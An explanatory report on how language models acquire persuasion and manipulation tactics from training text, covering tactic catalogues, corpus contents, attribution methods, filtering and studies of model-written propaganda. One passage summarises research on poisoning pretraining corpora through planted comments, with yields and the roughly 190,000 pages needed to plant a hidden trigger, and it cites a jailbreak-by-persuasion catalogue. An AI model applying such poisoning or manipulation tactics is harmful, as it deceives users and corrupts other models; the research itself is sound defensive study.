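# Language models and the persuasion tactics found in public writing

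## Persuasion tactics and where they are written down

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does through communication. Examples include a doctor's case for a vaccine, a car dealer's pitch and an election broadcast. People have studied it since antiquity. Aristotle sorted the means of persuasion into the speaker's credibility, the speech's reasoning and the audience's emotions. Later writers added textbooks, sales manuals and studies of propaganda, while other people wrote the adverts, speeches and arguments that those books describe.

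Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from enormous amounts of text, including a good deal of writing about persuasion tactics. They can now write persuasively, but it is less clear how much of that ability comes from reusing those tactics. When a model persuades someone, its words may follow a method that has been in print for decades, or they may work in a way that nobody has described. Telling these apart requires some agreement on what a tactic is and which tactics people already know.

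### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues divide influence into three kinds. Coercion works through incentives a person cannot refuse, such as a threat of violence. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or an action in a way the person could, at least in theory, resist.

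Persuasion in turn has two forms, rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. A shop bypasses customers' reasoning when it puts an overpriced item on the shelf to make the one next to it look cheap, without customers noticing the tactic. A person can, however, be aware of the pressure that weakens their reasoning. A client whose fitness coach shames him about his body knows that he feels ashamed, and may still sign up against his better judgement. Deception is manipulation that gives a person a false belief. Much manipulation involves no deception, since a person like the fitness client may believe nothing untrue.

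The two forms differ in method, whatever the outcome. Honest advice to cook a child a nutritious meal is still rational persuasion, even if it ends badly because nobody knew about the child's allergy. In practice the forms mix. The same coach may cite good evidence about exercise, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is hard to sustain in real conversations. Some authors avoid the difficulty by using the word "persuasion" only for the rational kind. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, prefer the broad sense, partly because a person or machine instructed to change someone's mind will probably do some of each. They also doubt that the two can always be clearly separated, and one of their examples is a case built from carefully selected true facts.

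A tactic is a repeatable way of persuading that people can name and describe, such as citing an authority. Writers on persuasion also use the terms device, technique, strategy and mechanism, with no consistent difference in meaning. Many tactics can be used for either rational persuasion or manipulation. Citing an authority is rational persuasion if the authority is a doctor who has studied the evidence, but manipulation if it is an actor in a white coat. Likewise, a persuader can mention a real deadline or invent one.

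### The catalogues

The best-known early catalogue of tactics is the Institute for Propaganda Analysis' *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937). Edward Filene, a department-store owner alarmed by how easily extremists seemed to sway the public, funded the Institute. Clyde Miller, a journalist on the faculty of Columbia University's Teachers College, directed it. The article was unsigned, but *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices* (Sproule, 2001) traced it to Miller's lectures and found an earlier version with six devices instead of seven.

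Of the final seven devices, name calling attaches an ugly label to an opponent so that the audience rejects him without looking at the evidence. Glittering generalities use appealing words, such as "freedom" and "honor", so that the audience approves without looking at the evidence. Transfer borrows the prestige of something people revere, like a flag or a church, and a testimonial borrows the good name of a person or institution. The plain-folks device presents the speaker as an ordinary person like the audience. Card stacking arranges facts, omissions and lies to favour one side. The band wagon is the claim that everybody else has already joined.

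Miller wanted readers to protect themselves, and within a few years an estimated one million schoolchildren were using the Institute's approach. But he explained how propagandists use each device and usually gave an example (for plain folks, a distiller's "It's our family's whiskey, neighbor"), so a reader who wanted to make propaganda could use the same page as instructions. Much of the literature on persuasion can be used in both ways. The devices fell out of favour around 1940, when American liberals wanted to rally opinion against Hitler and had less patience with a method that found propaganda on every side. They came back after the Vietnam War, and by 2001 Sproule could find them in school and college textbooks and on the internet.

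Social psychologists have studied why people comply, and Robert Cialdini condensed decades of their research into six principles. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computer research on persuasion, summarises them. People return favours (reciprocation) and try to act in line with their past commitments (consistency). When unsure, they copy others (social proof). They comply more readily with people they find attractive or similar to themselves (liking) and with apparent experts (authority), and they value things more when they are in short supply (scarcity).

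These principles are broader than tactics, and one principle can underlie several tactics. Consistency, for example, is a common explanation for the foot-in-the-door tactic, in which the persuader makes a small request first and a larger one later. *Compliance without pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) reports two experiments that tested the tactic in Palo Alto, California. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* examines their numbers in detail.

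In the first experiment, callers divided 156 women at random into four groups. Women in the first group answered a short telephone survey about household soaps. Those in the second agreed to answer but heard no questions, those in the third only listened to a description of the caller's organisation, and those in the fourth, the control group, received no call. Three days later, callers made a large request, asking the women to let five or six men into the house for two hours to count and classify their household products. Of the women who had answered the survey, 52.8% said yes, compared with 33.3% of those who had only agreed to answer, 27.8% of those who had only listened, and 22% of the control group.

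The second experiment is more famous. Residents heard one of four small requests, and two weeks later a different researcher asked them to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in their front yard. Of those first asked to display a three-inch safe-driving sign, 76% agreed. The other three small requests differed in topic, task or both, and 47% of the residents who heard them agreed to the large sign. Fewer than 20% of the control group agreed.

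These percentages cover everyone who received the first request, including those who refused. In the telephone experiment about a third refused, and none of them later agreed to the visit, so the rate among women who had answered the survey must have been close to 80%. That figure would overstate the tactic's effect, because people who agree to a stranger's first request are probably more obliging to begin with. The fair comparison is between whole groups, 52.8% against 22%.

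Computer scientists started using the catalogues because they needed labels for text. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) compiled 18 tactics from earlier lists. Six experts marked every instance in 451 news articles and found 7,485. Just over half were either loaded language, meaning words with a strong emotional charge, or name calling. The straw man, in which a writer swaps an opponent's position for a weaker one and refutes that, was among the rarest, with 15 instances. The list also includes whataboutism (answering a charge by accusing the accuser of hypocrisy), appeals to fear, slogans, repetition, and the black-and-white fallacy, which presents two options as the only ones.

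Much of Miller's list remains. Name calling and bandwagon appear under the same names, and testimonials now come under appeal to authority. Flag-waving, Miller's label for transfer in his early drafts, is back as an entry. Card stacking is gone because nobody can spot it without checking the article against outside sources, which is much the same reason the Institute gave in 1937 for calling it the hardest device to detect.

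The number of persuasion tactics varies from list to list. Da San Martino and colleagues mention lists of seven, at least 24 and, on Wikipedia, 69. They attribute the differences mainly to authors who leave some tactics out or define others more broadly. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) cites later projects that use 22 tactics for internet memes and 23 for news in several languages.

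Zeng and colleagues (2024) look beyond propaganda in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, which catalogues 40 persuasion tactics. The tactics fall under 13 broader strategies, by Bozdag and colleagues' count, and are further divided into ethical and unethical. In sample sentences aimed at a smoker, logical appeal means citing the risk of lung cancer and heart disease, negative emotion appeal means asking the smoker to picture the family's grief, and false information means claiming that a single puff can cause instant and irreversible brain damage.

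Zeng and colleagues took their terms and definitions from decades of published work in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing, including Cialdini's, and they map the entries to that literature. Their catalogue therefore contains only documented tactics. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) expanded it from 40 entries to 42 by splitting "Exploiting Weakness" into three narrower ones, not by adding newly discovered tactics.

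Other lists cover single tasks. Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, studied conversations in which one person tried to get another to give to charity, and labelled the persuaders' lines with ten tactics. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) uses a language model to label charity conversations with a longer list of 41 tactics. Five of the 41, including overloading the listener and inducing confusion, never appeared in those conversations.

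### How a language model is made

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers with no useful content. It first learns from a training corpus, a body of text that developers assemble. Jones and Bergen put the usual size of this corpus at hundreds of billions of words or more, far more than anyone reads in a lifetime.

In the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is near zero for a confident correct guess and large for a confident wrong one. The program adjusts all the model's numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. After enough repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts and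 the habits of many kinds of writing. It may learn, for example, that a request for money tends to follow the story of a family in need, which helps it predict the next line of a fundraising letter. No one has to teach this as a tactic, because a textbook in the corpus may describe it and thousands of letters may demonstrate it.

After this stage, a model can continue text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers then shape its behaviour through post-training. They may train it on example answers, and they may also collect preferences by having people or other models pick the better of two answers. In one common method, a second model learns to predict those choices, and its scores serve as a reward. Another method, as Jose and colleagues explain, skips the second model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answers. Developers can also base the reward on an outcome,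 such as whether a reader's opinion moved. Training on outcomes can reinforce a message that works even if nothing like it was in the corpus, so a model might learn new tactics this way.

The last factor is the prompt, the text that a user or developer gives the trained model. The model adds a likely next word to this text, then repeats the process. The prompt strongly affects the output but does not change the model's parameters.

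Jones and Bergen name three possible origins of persuasive output: examples in the training corpus, rewards for persuasion in later training, and instructions in the prompt. All three may contribute to a single message.

### Four levels of novelty

Because a model composes word by word, many of its sentences have never been written before. This is a weak kind of novelty. The four levels below separate it from stronger kinds; they are this report's own division and do not come from the literature. Suppose a charity asks a model to write an appeal for a town flooded by its river.

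At the lowest level, the model copies wording, such as "Please give whatever you can", a stock line in charity appeals, or a whole paragraph from an old charity leaflet.

The next level up is a documented tactic in new wording. The sentence "Twelve pounds dries out one classroom at Mill Lane School" may well be new, but the tactic is familiar. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026), which defines a set of tactics for donation requests, calls it logical appeal, the use of reasoning, evidence and statistics to show what a gift achieves.

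At the third level, the model selects or combines documented tactics in a new way. For example, the reader may have mentioned that she distrusts charities. The model's first message opens with the charity's independent rating (a credibility appeal), continues with a shopkeeper's account of the night of the flood (a personal story), and asks her only to forward the notice to one neighbour. A week later, a second message asks for money (foot-in-the-door). Each tactic is in the same set of definitions, but the sequence may be unique to her. New sequences are easy to produce, however. A catalogue of 40 tactics allows 59,280 ordered sequences of three different tactics, and surely nobody has tried most of them in a flood appeal. A new combination becomes interesting when it suits the reader better than one chosen by a competent fundraiser.

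The fourth level is an undocumented tactic. The example cannot be extended to this level, because anyone who could write down and explain such a tactic would have documented it. Apparent cases also tend to turn out to be known tactics. If appeals raised more money whenever they mentioned the colour of the flood water, a psychologist would probably call that vivid storytelling, which belongs to the second level. Even a tactic missing from every catalogue might appear in an old sales manual, so the catalogues are an uncertain guide to what is new. At most, an undocumented tactic can be described from the outside, as when Jones and Bergen raise the possibility of a model that, after training on rewards for changing minds, produces arguments whose power its own operators cannot understand.

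### New tactics and strong effects

How much money the flood appeal raises is separate from how novel it is. Persuasive effect means how far people's views or actions move compared with a control group, usually in percentage points. In Freedman and Fraser's telephone experiment, the effect was about 31 points for the whole survey group, including the women who refused the first request.

Documented tactics vary a great deal in how well they work, and some that appear in textbooks may not work at all. In door-in-the-face, the reverse of foot-in-the-door, the persuader opens with a request so large that most people refuse, then asks for something smaller. *50 year review of the door in the face message strategy* (2025) reports an average correlation of .14 between the tactic and agreeing to the request, and .08 between the tactic and carrying it out. If half of all the people in a study comply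 and the groups are equal in size, a correlation of .08 means that about 54% comply when the tactic is used and 46% when it isn't. Another well-known tactic is to remind people that they are free to refuse. An earlier review found that it worked, but Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique*, judged only seven of the studies to be at low risk of bias, and those seven together showed no effect.

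A model can also have a large effect without using any new tactics. It may have more relevant facts available than any human persuader, and it can hold thousands of conversations at little cost. Jones and Bergen give the example of the greenhouse effect, which very few people understand. Clear explanation is a very old tactic, but a model that explains the greenhouse effect clearly might shift opinions on climate change.

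People still often confuse the two ideas. "Superhuman persuasion" can mean either a secret method or an ordinary one used unusually well. People have also long inferred that a message is powerful because it uses a persuasion tactic. In 1937, the Institute for Propaganda Analysis told readers that the propaganda devices it listed make people believe and do things they would not if they thought calmly, but it offered examples but no measurements. Sproule writes that the experimenters who began measuring changes in attitude in the following years cared little whether a message counted as education or propaganda.

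In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier experiments with human participants did not track how often the models used manipulative tactics. A reader who suspects that a hidden method produced a large effect in one of those experiments therefore has no data to check. Akbulut and colleagues recorded both the tactics and their effects in experiments with 10,101 people. The frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how likely they were to succeed.

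## Persuasion in training text, and tracing outputs back to it

A training corpus can contain both descriptions and examples of a persuasion tactic. Psychology textbooks, sales manuals, encyclopedia articles and research papers describe tactics, while adverts, speeches, fundraising letters and propaganda use them, usually without naming them. For example, a charity that asks people for a signature in March and for money in April is using the tactic that encyclopedias call foot-in-the-door.

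Descriptions and demonstrations of a tactic probably teach a model different things. Descriptions link the tactic's name to its definition and to a reason it works, which should help when a user asks for the tactic by name. Demonstrations show how it sounds in a real appeal. Some texts also show whether the persuasion worked. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite strangers to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The deltas appear as text, so a model trained on these threads could learn which arguments tend to earn them.

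Examples of persuasion are easy to find in bulk. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) takes its samples from ChangeMyView, news articles labeled for propaganda, clickbait posts on Twitter, charity conversations and American election debates.

### What open corpora contain

Common Crawl, a non-profit that saves copies of web pages, supplies most of the text in the corpora that outsiders can inspect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, and 100% of those in two other open corpora, FineWeb and DCLM. Nobody appears to have counted the persuasion tactics in any of these corpora.

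The nearest published figures come from the English part of another web corpus, HPLT v2. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) sorted its pages by kind of text in *Register Always Matters*, using labels from an automatic classifier.

| Kind of text | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Wikis and information sites | 695 |
| News and blogs | 545 |
| Adverts and commercial sites | 421 |
| Opinion, including reviews and sermons | 416 |
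| Discussion forums | 314 |
| Recipes and instructions | 100 |
| Interviews and speeches | 32 |

The classifier also found 306 billion tokens of machine-translated text and 20 billion of lyrics and poems. Adverts and commercial sites make up roughly 15% of the total. The shares are approximate because a page can carry more than one label. The labels are also a rough guide to persuasion tactics, since a page selling a garden shed may give only the shed's measurements and price, and a news report may be full of loaded language.

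Descriptions of tactics are harder to count because the usual classifiers have no category for them. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl into 24 topics and 24 formats. Marketing falls under "Finance & Business", along with taxes and insurance, and speeches share a format with film and podcast transcripts. Wikipedia, an obvious source of definitions, supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, and articles about persuasion must be a tiny part of that.

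Political content is easier to count than persuasion. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classifies about 300,000 documents from the pretraining corpus of OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, as 4.2% left-leaning, 1.5% right-leaning and the rest neutral. In the example answers for post-training, the shares were 1.5% and 0.12%. These figures don't measure persuasion either, because a text's political leaning doesn't show whether it relies on evidence or manipulation. A politically neutral advert, for example, may be manipulative.

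Even rough counts are impossible for closed models, because most companies do not publish their training data. Lu, Sclar and colleagues note in *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) that companies such as OpenAI add private collections to public web text. Outsiders usually cannot find out whether those collections include a particular sales manual or psychology textbook.

### What the filters keep

Developers throw away most of what Common Crawl collects. Wettig and colleagues began with 1.6 trillion tokens and had 200 billion left after removing duplicates and pages that broke simple rules. Many developers then apply a quality filter, a small model that scores each page. The FineWeb-Edu filter scores educational value, while the DCLM filter scores resemblance to a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

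The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu filters both raised the share of knowledge articles, tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums, where people might describe persuasion tactics. The DCLM filter kept many more comment sections and much more creative writing than the FineWeb-Edu filter did. Filtering therefore probably tilts a corpus towards descriptions of persuasion, and the choice of filter affects how much everyday argument remains. This is an inference from the formats, because Wettig and colleagues did not look at persuasion.

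Developers also have a reason to drop adverts. Myntti and colleagues trained a separate model of 1.71 billion parameters on each kind of text and tested the models on science questions, common sense and general knowledge. The model trained on adverts and commercial sites was among the worst. To their surprise, the one trained on opinion was fourth best, ahead of the one trained on news. None of the tests measured persuasion, so a developer who follows such results could discard useful examples of persuasion without noticing.

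Some adverts never reach the filters, because advertising networks insert them after a page has started to load and Common Crawl saves the page as it was before that. Graf and colleagues found that the text of these adverts was missing from the saved pages. The advertising in web corpora is therefore mostly what companies write on their own sites.

### Propaganda in comment sections

Propagandists use automated accounts to post one message on many websites. Graf and colleagues estimated how much of this material would enter a training corpus if propagandists aimed it at language models. To avoid harming real websites, they replaced existing comments on saved pages with their own short question-and-answer texts.

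Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. The program that extracts plain text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Filters for formatting, language and quality then kept 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of the pages that reached them, or 5.5% overall. Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives 0.13%, about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3.

That comparison assumes a propagandist who tries every page in Common Crawl. A smaller campaign might aim for 250 documents, which earlier research found was enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. At a rate of 0.13%, the propagandist would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated accounts. The number could be higher, since strangers may not be able to post in every visible comment section.

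Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on corpora containing texts that praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these texts made up one token in a thousand, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% without them. Post-training on clean examples removed most of the difference, leaving 54.0% against 51.3%. The experiment is evidence that models can pick up the claims in propaganda, but it measured only which company a model favoured, not whether the model also learned the propagandist's tactics.

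Research on state media has the same limit. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a dataset of 118 million state-media articles. It cites a study that found media coordinated by the Chinese state in multilingual training corpora. Further training on this material made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

### Matching word sequences

The simplest way to trace an output is to search the training corpus for its words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public. The data for one of these models contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

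The tool first finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the corpus. It keeps the longest version of each, and no stretch can run past the end of a sentence. Scanning trillions of tokens for every answer would take too long, so the developers sorted all the positions in the corpus in advance by the text that follows them, much as a dictionary sorts words. The tool can then go straight to where a phrase would fall in that order and compare it with the entries next to it.

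Next, the tool discards common stretches. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favours long phrases and rare words. The tool fetches up to ten documents for each remaining stretch, merges overlaps, and ranks the documents by the distinctive words they share with the user's prompt and the answer. The search takes about four and a half seconds for an average answer.

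In one example, an OLMo model wrote a Tolkien-style story that included the words "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same words in fan fiction about hobbits. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the matching document caused the output. The phrase may appear in many other documents, and the model might have written it without training on this one.

Small changes in wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The new names broke long matches into short fragments that many documents share, and for passages of more than 15 tokens the true source often no longer ranked first. A fundraising letter would probably be just as hard to trace if a model changed the town, the sum requested and the name of the school.

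Lu and colleagues turned matching into a score, the Creativity Index. For a given length, they calculate the share of a text's words that fall outside every matching sequence of at least that length. The index adds up these shares over a range of lengths. For example, the sentence "Please give whatever you can to the Mill Lane School" has ten words. If the web contains the first five in that order, but no other run of five or more words from the sentence, then the sentence is 50% unique at a length of five words and 100% unique at a length of six. A looser version of the index also counts close paraphrases as matches, which it detects by measuring how far apart the words of two passages are in meaning.

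Speech writing is the closest task to persuasion in Lu and colleagues' tests. They gave models the opening sentence of an existing speech, had them continue it, and searched 900 million web documents for matches, excluding any that quoted the original. The human speeches scored 115% higher for originality than the models' versions. The gap was smaller for novels (52%) and poems (31%). But the human speeches were famous, and the models, which included ChatGPT and Llama 2, are far behind current ones. Post-training seems to have made the models' wording more conventional, since it lowered their scores on novels by 30% when only exact matches counted.

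Matching can detect copied wording, the lowest of the four levels of novelty. Matching that also accepts paraphrases can catch some cases at the next level, where a documented tactic appears in new wording. It catches them only when the new sentence stays close to a particular old one, so a low match rate is not evidence of a new tactic. A great speech can score very high on the Creativity Index while relying on tactics Aristotle would have recognised.

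### Influence functions

Data attribution is the general name for methods that estimate which training texts contributed to an output. Influence functions are the best-known kind that does not depend on shared words. They estimate how the model's output would change if one training text had counted for slightly more during training. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, give the standard formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

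I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- z is a training text, and x is the output under investigation, such as an appeal for flood victims.
- L is the training penalty, which is low for text that the model finds probable.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient, a list with one entry for each of the model's parameters. Each entry is the rate at which the penalty on z rises as that parameter rises. ∇L(x) is the same list for the output.
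- H, the Hessian, is a table of how quickly those rates themselves change, averaged over the whole training corpus. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
- The raised ᵀ means that the formula multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

The formula assumes that training has brought the average penalty to its minimum. Giving z slightly more weight moves that minimum, and the parameters shift by −H⁻¹∇L(z) per unit of added weight. Multiplying this shift by ∇L(x) gives the change in the penalty on the output. A negative result means that more weight on z would make the output more likely.

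For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers must approximate it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) developed a version called TrackStar in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. TrackStar compresses each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, reduces the weight of components that many texts share, and scales all gradients to the same length so that long documents do not dominate. They applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model and its whole corpus of 365 million passages.

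One test of TrackStar used 5,415 simple facts, such as the city where Cadillac was founded. An ordinary text search, which ranks passages by the words they share with the query, found a passage supporting the fact among its top ten results 84.5% of the time, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. Training the model for one extra step on a passage raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11% for TrackStar's passages and 0.83% for those from the text search.

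A passage that states a fact is therefore often not the one that most influences the model's answer. Some of TrackStar's results make sense on reflection, such as a passage about another person with the same first name. Others are baffling, such as its top result for Cadillac, a podcast page about comics and the film character Happy Gilmore. If tactics behave like facts, the textbook page that defines foot-in-the-door may have had little influence on a model's use of it.

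Li and colleagues had worse results with three approximate methods for finding the training examples behind a harmful reply. They fine-tuned two models of 7 billion parameters on small sets of harmful and harmless examples. With 20 examples of each kind, the methods identified a harmful one at least 82% of the time. With 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples, their success rate fell to between 0.1% and 21%. A simpler method, comparing the models' internal activity on two texts, worked at least 96% of the time in the same test.

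They give three reasons: the approximations of H contain errors, training may stop before the penalty reaches its minimum, and a change in parameters does not always produce a matching change in behaviour. But their test assumes that the harmful examples caused the harmful reply. One method traced instructions for insider trading to a text about recycling paper, perhaps because both are numbered lists.

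Persuasive text has the same problem, because topic, format, tone and tactic all affect the gradient. Influence functions can in principle detect a documented tactic in new wording, but a high score for an old flood appeal might only mean that both texts are about floods. One remedy is to compare texts that differ only in the tactic. Brazilek and Dunn (2026) tried something similar in *Assert, don't describe*, with pairs of short passages about animal welfare that differed in one feature, such as emotional or neutral wording. They found TrackStar and another attribution method unstable on these pairs, because noise obscured the small difference.

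Different attribution methods also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 of them on seven fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, internal activity, similarity of meaning or shared words. Agreement between methods of different types was low and depended heavily on the task. A claim that a certain text lies behind a persuasive message should therefore rest on more than one type of method.

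### Retraining with texts removed

The most direct way to test whether certain texts contribute to a model's use of a persuasion tactic is to train one model on the full corpus and another, with identical settings, on the corpus without those texts. If the tactic is rarer in the second model's output, the texts probably contributed to it. Training a third model with an equal amount of randomly chosen text removed instead shows how much of the change comes from having less data.

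This test is practical only for small models because retraining takes so much computing. Graf and colleagues needed about nine hours on four powerful servers for each model of 1.3 billion parameters, and the largest models take far more. A small model may also write too poorly to persuade anyone, so the models researchers can practically retrain are not the ones whose persuasion matters most.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, tested an attribution method on literary style by retraining a model. They first trained a very small model on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. Their method adjusts the model slightly towards a generated sentence and slightly away from it, then finds the training passages whose penalties change most. When they removed the top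 20, 50 or 100 passages and retrained, the penalty on the generated sentence rose more than when they removed passages chosen by text search or TrackStar.

Berdoz and colleagues retrained for only four samples, but the result is encouraging, because style is more like a tactic than a fact is. A style, like a tactic, can appear in writing on any subject, and no single passage contains all of it. Their method's advantage over the others grew as they looked at more passages per sentence, and they suggest that stylistic influence is usually spread over many texts.

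Researchers can also leave a whole dataset out of training. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) does this to check estimates of which datasets affected toxic, biased and false output. The model had 125 million parameters and was trained on eight datasets, but eight were too few for a statistically significant result. A similar experiment could remove all of ChangeMyView, or every charity appeal.

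Retraining can test for higher levels of novelty than the other methods can. It can show whether a model still uses a documented tactic when trained without the texts that contain it, and whether it still combines two tactics when no remaining text combines them. It cannot directly identify an undocumented tactic, because there are no known texts to remove. At best, it could show that a model reinvents a known tactic when trained on data with no trace of it, which requires finding and removing every trace.

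### Mathematical procedures as an analogy

Research on how language models answer mathematical questions suggests what tracing a persuasion tactic might reveal. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied influence functions to 5 million training documents and two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It compared factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, with simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line.

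The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, but the answer to a mathematical question almost never did. The documents that influenced the mathematical answers often used formulas or code to show how to solve the same kind of problem with different numbers. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, and each document usually had less influence than in the factual questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from many documents rather than looking up answers.

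A persuasion tactic is also a procedure. Foot-in-the-door works the same way whether the final request is for money, a signature or a sign in the garden. If models learn tactics the way they seem to learn to calculate slopes, thousands of letters about other causes might each have a small influence on a flood appeal that a model writes. Searching for a single source of the appeal would then be pointless, even if every tactic in it came from the training text.

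The analogy is still untested. Mathematical procedures have a fixed form and a correct answer, whereas a tactic may just be a choice of what to mention first. The evidence also depends on influence functions, which Li and colleagues distrust. Ruis and colleagues did check their method on a fine-tuned model. The model's accuracy fell further when they removed the documents the method ranked highest than when they removed random ones.

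### Tracing a persuasive message

No published study appears to have traced a model's persuasive messages back to its training texts. Brazilek and Dunn's work comes closest. After their attribution methods proved unstable, they fine-tuned models on the animal-welfare passages and measured how the models' stance changed. Assertive, moral and emotional language strengthened the models' support for animal welfare, while hedged language weakened it. The models did not try to persuade anyone, so the results don't show how a model learns to influence people.

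A proper study would need a catalogue of tactics and a model whose training corpus is fully public. Researchers would use the catalogue to label both the model's messages and the corpus, marking which texts describe a tactic and which demonstrate it. They would then use several types of attribution to find candidate sources, and retrain the model without them. Training one model without the descriptions and another without the demonstrations would show which form matters more. They would also need to test the messages on people, since a retrained model might use a tactic just as often but less skilfully.

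Myntti and colleagues have already trained separate models on adverts, opinion, forums and speeches, but tested them only on standard benchmarks. An easier first step would be to have each of these models continue the same fundraising letter, then label the tactics in the results. This would give a rough idea of what models learn from each kind of text.

### Filtering persuasion out

If models learn the tactics from training text, developers could try to filter out the text that contains them. Filtering has worked for at least one narrow subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters after removing text related to biological threats from the training corpus. The models did no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens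 of such text. But they could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt.

Persuasion would be much harder to remove from training text than dangerous biology. Dangerous biology has specialist terms that rarely appear in other writing, so a filter can find most of it without discarding much else. Persuasion has no specialist vocabulary and appears in reviews, sermons, political speeches, job applications and letters to landlords. In the web corpus that Myntti and colleagues studied, adverts and opinion alone make up more than 800 billion tokens. Removing them would also remove many examples of people giving good reasons for what they believe.

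Removing only manipulation from the training text is difficult because a filter often cannot identify it from the text alone. "Offer ends Friday" reads the same whether the deadline is real or invented. Removing only descriptions of the tactics would be easier, since textbooks and encyclopedia articles name them. But that would leave in the examples of the tactics being used, and the model would probably be worse at recognising and explaining manipulation when a user asked about it.

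Developers can filter propaganda when they define it by publisher or subject. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filter out Russian state propaganda, citing official lists of restricted websites such as those from Latvia's media regulator. They also filter Russian-language text by topic, reasoning that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects and leaves mostly the state's version online. This removes a particular government's claims, but the tactics behind them, such as name calling and appeals to fear, are still plentiful in the rest of the corpus.

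Even if the training data were perfectly filtered, anyone could paste a list of persuasion tactics into a conversation. A list of 40 tactics with definitions and examples fits on a few pages, whereas the knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues removed is technical and takes some effort to assemble.

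## The tactics models write, on request and unasked

To see which persuasion tactics models use, researchers can label persuasive text they requested from the models, as well as ordinary conversations in which nobody asked for persuasion. Models use documented tactics in both settings, but in very different proportions, and neither mix closely matches the mix in people's writing.

### Propaganda on request

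Jose and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 to write articles from short theses, either as one-sided propaganda or as neutral news. They produced the theses by having a model reduce each of 1,000 news articles, 553 of them propaganda, to its main claim. The theses ranged from contentious ones, such as one about Brexit and the Irish border, to harmless ones, such as one about Bahrain welcoming more workers from the Philippines.

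Jose and colleagues trained detectors on human writing to analyse the articles. They used 844 labelled articles to train a propaganda detector to distinguish propaganda from other news. A tactic detector checked single sentences for six common tactics from Da San Martino and colleagues' catalogue. Three people also labelled 200 of Llama's articles without seeing the detectors' output. Their labels matched the propaganda detector's closely, but matched the tactic detector's only moderately for most tactics. Jose and colleagues excluded one tactic, casting doubt on someone's credibility, from their results because the labels matched so poorly.

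| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share classed as propaganda when the request was for propaganda | 99% | 77% | 99% |
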